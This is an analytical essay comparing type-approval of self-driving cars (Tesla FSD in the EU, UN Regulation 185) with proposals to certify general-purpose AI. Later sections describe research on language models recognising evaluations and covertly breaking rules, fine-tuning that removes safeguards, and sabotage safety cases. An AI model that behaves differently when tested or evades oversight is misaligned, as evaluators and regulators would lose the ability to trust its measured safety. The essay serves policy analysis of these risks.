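The committee discussed the system in June and October without voting. The October discussion lasted 25 minutes, according to Loupia's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (2026). The next meeting has moved from 1 to 15 December, as Reuters reported in *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

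Germany's transport minister came out in favour of approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). France, one of the strongest critics, announced on 4 December that it would also vote in favour. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that France has asked Tesla for enhanced monitoring on French roads. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population, so the proposal now has a good chance of passing, but Tesla still needs the support of 15 countries. According to Jakobi, the Commission has also written that everyone involved considers further technical changes necessary before an EU-wide approval.

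### What a crash recorder should keep

UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems, which have no supervising driver to catch the network's mistakes. Negotiators in Geneva have therefore had to discuss the network itself, starting with what investigators will find after a crash.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* lists two proposals that the European Commission sent to the UN group on data recorders on 20 March 2025, one for end-to-end systems and one on data about objects. Germany had commented on the recording of objects ten days earlier. A car with modular driving software can easily log the objects it detects. The maker of an end-to-end car may first have to train the model to list objects as an extra output, and the car's path may not depend on that list.

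GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* reports that in early 2026 the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain jointly proposed recorder provisions for the draft of Regulation 185, and that the carmakers' and suppliers' associations submitted their own. In May the UN group on automated driving still listed recorders among the provisions to improve, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Camera images are probably more useful than object lists for an end-to-end system, because the maker can feed them to the same network again. Suppose a car fails to brake for a man pushing a bicycle at dusk. Engineers can replay the images and check that the network chooses the same path. Then they can brighten the scene, remove the bicycle or move the man, and see which change makes the car brake. If it brakes only in the brighter version, poor light is a likely cause. Engineers can explain the failure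 this way without reading the network's weights.

The method requires the exact version of the network and the images as the network received them. A compressed recording may omit faint details that affected the decision. Many driving models also use stored information from the preceding seconds, so a recording that starts too late would not reproduce the decision.

### Gaps in Regulation 185

Another UN paper lists gaps in Regulation 185 for end-to-end systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

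| Subject | Gap or proposal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No explicit requirements for quality or control over the life cycle | A new dataset leaves out the wheelchair images that fixed an earlier fault |
| Safety management | Should cover AI governance, including data and AI risks | Nobody has the authority to reject a dataset |
| Learned monitors | Need independent evidence | The monitor and the driving network learned from the same images and share a blind spot |
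| Track tests | Should set safety limits and forbidden behaviours, not one correct path | The car passes a parked van at 1.1 metres in one run and 1.3 in the next |
| Simulation | Should compare the spread of outcomes, not a single figure | Two sets of runs have the same average, but one includes collisions |
| Model identity | Unclear what the software number identifies when weights or data change | Two different networks carry the same number |
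| Cybersecurity | Should cover tampering with training data and hidden triggers | A particular sticker makes the car ignore a stop sign |
| Fleet updates | Unclear when a retrained network needs a new approval | A maker treats every retraining as a minor change |

A simulator can match the average result of track tests and still miss rare crashes. Suppose a simulated car stops 3 metres short of a dummy in each of 100 runs. On the track, the real car stops 3.1 metres short in 97 runs and hits the dummy in the other three. The average is about 3 metres in both cases, so comparing averages would make the simulator look accurate. The paper asks for guidance on the minimum number of runs and on how closely the two sets of outcomes have to agree.

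Two networks can share a software number under Regulation 156, so investigators who want to replay a crash would need the maker's register to identify the network the car was using.

Most of these gaps also exist in modular systems. A modular car's pedestrian detector is also trained on data, can share a blind spot with its monitor, and changes when the maker retrains it. The gaps are harder to make up for in an end-to-end model because it provides fewer intermediate results to work with.

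### Japan's three steps

Japan has been collecting the views of governments and industry on end-to-end driving. Its status update, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers explainability and the tracing of causes, safety in unknown scenarios, training data and retraining, how far existing rules apply, and other matters such as technology neutrality. The common view was that Regulation 185 generally applies to end-to-end systems and that they should not be a special case. Respondents also agreed that it is important to be able to explain a failure and find its cause.

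One practical argument against a separate category for end-to-end systems is that nobody could define it well. A maker could add an object list as a side output and claim that its system was no longer end-to-end, although the car drove as before. Stricter rules for end-to-end systems might also push makers towards modular systems that were easier to document but less safe. The case for special treatment is that an authority used to modular systems may accept the same documents for an end-to-end one, without noticing that the tests behind them no longer isolate perception. That problem calls for additional questions about evidence, which the authority could ask about any learned system.

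Japan proposes to explore explainability further, as a basis for finding causes and correcting them, and to move to the second of three steps. In that step, governments would discuss how to respond, possibly by amending Regulation 185 or revising its guidance. New guidance would be quicker to agree on, but an authority could not refuse approval merely because a manufacturer had ignored it.

The replay of the man with the bicycle suggests that a useful requirement might be for the maker to identify the cause of a failure. If the maker knows only that the car hit him, it can add similar images, retrain the network and show that the new version brakes in the recorded scene, but it may have fixed little more than that scene. If it knows that poor light was the cause, it can test the new version on children, cyclists and people in wheelchairs at dusk, and an authority can check whether it ran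 those tests.

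## What the vehicle record suggests for general-purpose AI

Negotiators in Geneva are still discussing whether a carmaker must be able to explain why its learned driving system failed. Legislators have begun to ask similar things of companies that develop general-purpose AI, models that can do many tasks and be built into many products. The best known are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can draft contracts or write software. Some can also act on a user's behalf through other programs.

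Some developers want the state to treat these models much as it treats vehicles. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared AI with "cars, airplanes, or drugs". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block the release of a model that failed its tests.

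### Duties the two fields share

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model, but some existing duties resemble parts of vehicle law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the American think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and finds four duties in all of them. The developer writes a safety framework explaining how it will find and limit severe risks, publishes at least a redacted version, assesses each model's dangerous capabilities, and takes measures against them.

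| Vehicle rules | Closest equivalent for general-purpose AI | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Safety framework | EU Code of Practice; laws in California, New York and Illinois |
| Audit by an outside body | Yearly compliance audit | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Tests by the authority before approval | Government testing before release | United States, voluntary |
| In-service reporting | Incident reports | EU, California, New York, Illinois |
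| Suspension or recall | Order to restrict or withdraw a model | EU |

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required every provider of general-purpose AI models to document its models and have a copyright policy. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes a systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Under the voluntary Code of Practice that supplies the details, providers use outside evaluators unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified people.

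California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. California's law, SB 53, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. The law holds each company to a framework the company writes itself, much as UL 4600 lets a carmaker set its own targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. In July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators, but they removed it before the final version, even though *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the governor, had recommended "trust but verify".

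Illinois kept the outside check by requiring developers to pay an independent firm to audit their compliance every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Massachusetts Senate has passed a clause that would have outsiders test the models themselves. The clause will lapse unless both chambers agree on it by 5 January 2027, as Mendelsohn explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

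Nothing comparable is compulsory at the federal level. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). Congress has several proposals for binding rules. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require outside audits and license private bodies to judge the largest developers. OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), which has been in committee since 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Stanton expects prospects for AI laws to improve when the Democrats take control of Congress in January (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

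AI developers have also borrowed the safety case. In November 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of arguments that a much stronger model would not sabotage the people using it. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its models could not yet carry out a hidden plan, because they had done poorly on tests of stealth and of awareness of their own situation. The same year Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model to be very low but not completely negligible, and METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the reasoning.

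An inability argument holds that an AI model is acceptable because it lacks a dangerous capability. Such arguments have no counterpart in cars, where a pedestrian detector becomes safer as it becomes more capable. When a general-purpose model gets better at hacking or chemistry, the evidence that made it acceptable no longer holds, and its developer needs a different argument, usually about safeguards.

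### Why the AI Act leaves cars to type-approval

The AI Act exempts vehicles from most of its high-risk rules because it divides products into two groups according to the law that already covers them. For toys, lifts and medical devices, EU law sets broad safety goals, industry standards supply the detail, and an independent body or the maker checks the product. The AI Act follows the same approach, so its requirements fit into those checks.

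Detailed technical rules and public authorities govern cars, aircraft, ships and trains. The preamble to the EU AI Act explains that legislators did not want to interfere with existing approval and enforcement in these sectors. Amendments to eight sector laws require the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account, but they set no deadline.

Because of the exemption, carmakers do not have to put every retrained network through two parallel assessments. But it also frees them from the Act's requirement that training data for high-risk systems be relevant and sufficiently representative, and UN Regulation 185 has no explicit requirement of that kind. A carmaker with no wheelchair users in its training images would probably breach the Act's requirement if it applied to cars.

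The exemption covers the driving system. If a carmaker builds another company's language model into its cars, that company still has the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A network that only drives is not a general-purpose model, however large it is.

### The argument from vehicles

The case for certifying general-purpose AI often starts from cars: public authorities have approved vehicles that run on learned components, so they can approve other learned systems. The conclusion follows only if the other systems share the features that made approval of vehicles possible:

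1. The system works in a bounded domain.
2. People agree on what counts as harm and can compare the system with a human.
3. Someone can count how much people use it.
4. The version on the market is the one the authority assessed.
5. The authority can run its own tests.
6. Failures come to light, and someone can stop or undo them.
7. The system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

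Vehicles themselves have some of these features only in part.

### A bounded domain

A permit can limit the damage a vehicle's mistakes do, as the low speed did for the cart in Eiheiji. A general-purpose model comes with no such limit, since the same weights can run a homework tutor and manage a company's servers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that assessors find it hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system.

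*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), written by safety engineers, treats context of use as the main difference between their field and AI safety. Engineers practise downstream safety, which assesses a system in its context of use, such as a car's operational design domain. AI developers practise upstream safety, which looks for properties that matter in any context, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to build a bomb. The paper suggests that each field could borrow from the other. For example, engineers routinely ask whether two sensors could fail for the same reason, and developers could ask the same about the multiple safeguards they put on a model.

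General-purpose AI differs from a driving network in its outputs rather than in the variety of its inputs, since camera images also vary without limit. A driving network can only steer, accelerate and brake, and physics limits the consequences, whereas a language model can produce working malware or advice that somebody acts on in another country.

Limiting a model's tools brings back part of the boundary. If a shop lets a model grant refunds of up to €50, one per customer, then 1,000 conversations can cost it at most €50,000 in refunds. An auditor can calculate this without knowing anything about the network, just as an authority can for the energy of a car at a given speed. Nobody can set a similar limit on the harm from information a model provides, such as help with making a weapon.

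The boundary could also weaken on the vehicle side. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) disputes that only narrow AI is suitable for cars, and expects general AI to handle rare situations better at higher levels of automation. The permit for a car using general AI would still limit where it drives, but would no longer describe what its network can do.

### An agreed harm and a human baseline

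There is no agreed crash rate for the competent and careful driver described in the UN and British rules, even though everyone agrees that a road death is a harm and governments have counted road deaths for a century.

The Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement even on the key risks of general-purpose AI. American state laws concentrate on disasters, typically single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

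The FRONTIER Act proposes a test that resembles a positive risk balance. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose people agreed that a model's benefits were worth 1,000 lives a year, and that it might contribute to a disaster killing 100 million people. If the chance of the disaster is one in a million each year, the expected loss is 100 lives a year and the model passes, but at one in 10,000 the expected loss is 10,000 lives and the model fails. Nobody can distinguish between those two chances by measurement when the event has never happened.

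Researchers do have one usable human baseline, which is what people can achieve without the model. In a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 25 per cent on average with only the internet and 63 per cent with help from Claude Opus 4. The trial scored written plans, and the link between a plan and an attack is at least as uncertain as the link between hard braking and injuries in Tesla's studies. The trial also did not establish how much help is too much.

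Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw the opposite lesson from cars. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* counts more than 278,000 American road deaths between 2018 and 2024, after Congress failed to pass two bills on automated vehicles, and warns of an "invisible graveyard" of people who die because of delay. They apply the same warning to AI laws. The warning is sound for cars because early deployment and delay both lead to deaths on the same roads, so a regulator can compare them.

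The number of deaths the bills would have prevented is much less certain, and the paper concedes that they would not have prevented every death. Preventing a tenth of them would have required driverless cars that never caused a death to replace roughly a tenth of American driving throughout those years. The technology was nowhere near that in 2018, when Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Benefits and harms are harder to compare for general-purpose AI. Faster software development and a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, affect different people and have no common unit.

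### Exposure that someone can count

A crash count means little without the distance driven, so the International Transport Forum recommends that incident reports include data on distances and driving environments. Few companies publish this data. There is not much data on driverless lorries yet, and according to CCJ's *Manufacturer self-certification of AVs?*, past statistics are of little use for measuring their accident risk.

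General-purpose AI has no obvious equivalent of the mile. A developer could count conversations, words or hours of work, but a request for a recipe and a request about a virus don't carry the same risk. The transparency and reporting duties in the FRONTIER Act don't require developers to report how much their models are used. If one developer reported ten incidents and another reported one, the government could not tell from the reports whose models were safer. NHTSA already has this problem with its crash reports.

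Disasters are also too rare for developers to establish a model's safety by counting them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model contributes to a disaster less than once in ten years, its developer would need about 30 years without one, but developers replace their models within months. Carmakers have the same problem with deaths, but they can count injuries and minor crashes in the meantime. It is not yet known whether small AI incidents predict large ones.

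Road statistics are also based on the assumption that dangerous situations arise more or less by chance, but someone who wants to misuse a model chooses the situation and can keep trying. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, a person who makes 10,000 different attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, and can then publish the wording that worked. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse, which much frontier AI law is almost entirely about.

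### A version that stays the same

Developers freeze the weights of a released model, as carmakers do, and a checksum could identify those weights just as well. But a language model's behaviour also depends on the instructions a business customer writes for it, the tools it can use and the documents it reads. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* calls for consistent behaviour across the whole vehicle fleet, but businesses buy general-purpose models largely because they can customise their behaviour.

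Many customers can also fine-tune a model, meaning retrain it on their own examples, much as if car owners could retrain their pedestrian detectors. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less.

The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this. A developer would have to publish a new report after a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how people can use a model that calls for another risk assessment. Such a change could be a new feature, the release of the model's weights or a new way to fine-tune it. The Department of Commerce would write the criteria within 180 days. Under UN Regulation 156, carmakers must consider the broader question of whether the earlier test results still cover the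 product.

Like a series of small vehicle updates, the EU Code's exception for similar models could let risk build up without any outsider evaluating the total change.

### An authority that can run its own tests

A government can test a language model much faster than a car. It can run many copies at once and finish a million prompts in days, while a million ten-minute runs on a single track would take 19 years. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* describes agreements of May 2026 under which Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let CAISI, a US government centre, test models before and after release. Developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The equivalent for an end-to-end car would be to test the driving network without emergency braking or a supervising driver.

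These agreements are voluntary, and a developer that dislikes the results can still release the model. OpenAI has proposed making CAISI's evaluation mandatory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI still could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time. Under type-approval, by contrast, a car stays off the market until the authority decides.

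Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative proposal, would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It would also have governments and industry set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want the government to have a similar power. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office may already evaluate a model itself if the information a provider supplies is insufficient.

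More tests do not help if they measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Car testers have a simpler task, since a car either stops before the dummy or hits it. Known tests are also a problem for AI, because questions from a published test can end up in the training data, where a model can learn the answers.

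Regulators also depend on the companies they regulate for expertise. Stamp's *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems* argues that this imbalance of information makes it easier for industry to capture an authority. The Dutch authority's offer to let Tesla suggest ways to reduce its testing illustrates the danger. AI rules are harder for outsiders to scrutinise than vehicle rules, whose drafts and comments anyone can read. In August 2026 the White House met the leading companies to settle how it would treat frontier models, and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Amodei also worries about the reverse danger, and wants any power to block a release to include protection against political favouritism.

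### Failures that come to light and can be undone

A car crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle, a police report and sometimes witnesses, but the main record of an incident involving a general-purpose model is often the developer's own logs. Regulators therefore depend on the company for evidence, as California's officials depended on Cruise. The harm can also appear years later and in a different place, for instance when a thief exploits a flaw in code a model wrote.

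In the 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the engineer Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, compares AI in vehicles with general-purpose AI. She argues that automation moves human error from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, when the code is written, where it stays hidden and is much harder to deal with. She considers testing, mostly in the real world, the main remedy. Real-world testing suits cars on a limited number of streets better than a model that reaches millions of people on its first day.

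Reporting deadlines for vehicles and general-purpose AI are similar. NHTSA requires a report within five days of a fatal crash. The EU Code allows ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But an AI developer first has to find out that its model contributed to the harm, whereas a carmaker knows that its car was in the crash.

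A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it within minutes, faster than most carmakers can fix a fleet. Governments can also restrict access quickly. According to CSIS, the US government used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But nobody can recall weights that a developer has published or a thief has copied. Waymo could update every car it recalled, but a company that publishes a model's weights usually does not know how many copies exist. The FRONTIER Act would make unauthorised access to weights a reportable incident, but reporting the loss would not reverse it.

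### Behaviour that does not depend on the test

Vehicle regulators have dealt with products that could detect when they were being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run the full exhaust treatment only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015, and the EU introduced a road test for emissions two years later.

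Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that recognised emissions tests. There is no evident reason for a driving network to drive differently on a test track, though it may do so by accident if the track looks unlike a street. Language models can recognise tests without being programmed to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group.

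Recognising a test can also change what a model does. Later in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

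A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort an approval. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of tasks it classifies as real and 0.1 per cent of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90 per cent of evaluations and 10 per cent of real tasks as tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.6 per cent, while the rate in use will be 4.5 per cent. Running more evaluations would make the 0.6 per cent estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in use.

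*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* recommends judging systems by data, without requiring safety engineers to study the design of the network, and suggests that this principle can apply in other fields. This is reasonable for cars, but if a model can recognise when it is being tested, the assessor also needs evidence from real use or from inside the network.

The equivalent of road-testing Volkswagen's cars would be to check how a model behaves with its actual users, which raises privacy problems that vehicle emissions tests do not. Evaluators inside the company could also compare test results with the company's records. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such evaluators, with access like that of employees, among its five principles for legislation, and Anthropic has begun to work with some evaluators of this kind. The FRONTIER Act would require developers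 to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. EU emissions law bans carmakers from installing devices that defeat the test, but it was not written for a system that learns to defeat the test by itself.

### Certify the model, the use or the developer

Authorities could certify a model, each use of it or the company that develops it, and vehicle law provides for all three in some form.

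| | The model | Each use | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest vehicle equivalent | Approval of a driving system on its own, which Britain is considering | Approval of a vehicle and the place where it drives | Audit of the safety management system |
| What the authority examines | What one version can do, and its safeguards | A product in its setting | Framework, staff, records and decisions |
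| Examples for AI | Anthropic's proposal; China's tests of chatbots | AI Act's high-risk rules; approval of medical devices | California, New York and Illinois laws; FRONTIER Act |
| Suits | Dangers that do not depend on the use | Harm that people can count | Risks that nobody can measure yet |
| Main weakness | Customers change the behaviour afterwards | Misses criminals and unplanned uses | Sets no minimum level of safety |

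The vehicle record most strongly supports certifying particular uses of AI. The Dutch authority could approve Tesla's car and its supervising driver together without knowing much about the network. An authority can do the same for a language model that summarises patients' records by defining the harm, comparing the model's errors with those of doctors, and limiting what the product may do. But the hospital's supplier usually does not control the model inside its product. Britain's officials saw a similar difficulty in approving a driving system separately from the cars that use it. Certifying uses also does nothing about someone who asks a model for help with an attack, since an attacker does not apply for approval.

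Certifying the model is the only one of the three that tests directly for that danger. It may also be feasible, because the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers. Anthropic's proposal, as Quartz (2026) describes it, covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. It limits the tests to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The narrow list makes the task manageable, but a model that recognises tests could most easily defeat those for loss of control.

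China has a numerical pass mark for chatbots. Companies must pass a security assessment before they open a chatbot to the public, and a 2024 technical standard has them check at least 1,000 answers, of which at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. A test engineer can apply this threshold as easily as a stopping distance. But a service that gave a million answers a day could meet the standard with 100,000 unacceptable ones. Most of the standard's categories also concern forbidden or discriminatory content, while American frontier AI laws focus on catastrophes.

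Certifying developers requires the least knowledge of models, which probably explains why legislators have started there. Like the UN's process rules, it sets no minimum level of safety. The FRONTIER Act tries to make up for this by separating two jobs, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains. An auditor checks that a company follows its framework, and a licensed verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. Verifiers would report at least every six months and could lose their licence if models they had passed turned out not to be safe enough. That risk would give them a reason to be strict, which the independent adviser on the Nimrod seems to have lacked. They would still choose their own methods, subject to the government's approval.

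The danger with this option is that a company could be certified for doing safety work, whether or not the work was informative. In 2017 Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander coined the term "probative blindness" for safety work that makes people more confident without telling them much about the real risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on their paper in its critique of safety cases for frontier AI. A yearly audit could have this flaw if the auditor confirmed that a company had run all its tests and nobody asked whether the model had recognised them as tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that even the best current practice is a suitable standard. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls Anthropic's own level "woefully inadequate".

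Whichever option Congress chooses, it also has to decide what legal protection a certificate gives a company. Under American vehicle law, a state may not set a safety standard that differs from a federal one for the same aspect of performance, but a carmaker that meets the federal standard can still be liable for the harm its cars cause. The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws, and Frazier and Thierer want Congress to stop states from regulating the development of models. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain subject to liability even if they comply. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points.

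Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan, promoted by the non-profit Fathom, in which companies would volunteer to have outside panels certify their models and applications and would receive some form of legal protection in return. The protection would encourage companies to take part. But assessors would issue these certificates on partial evidence, as vehicle authorities do. In the United States, a court can still examine a carmaker's evidence after a crash. Legal protection could remove that later check for AI companies where certification is least reliable.
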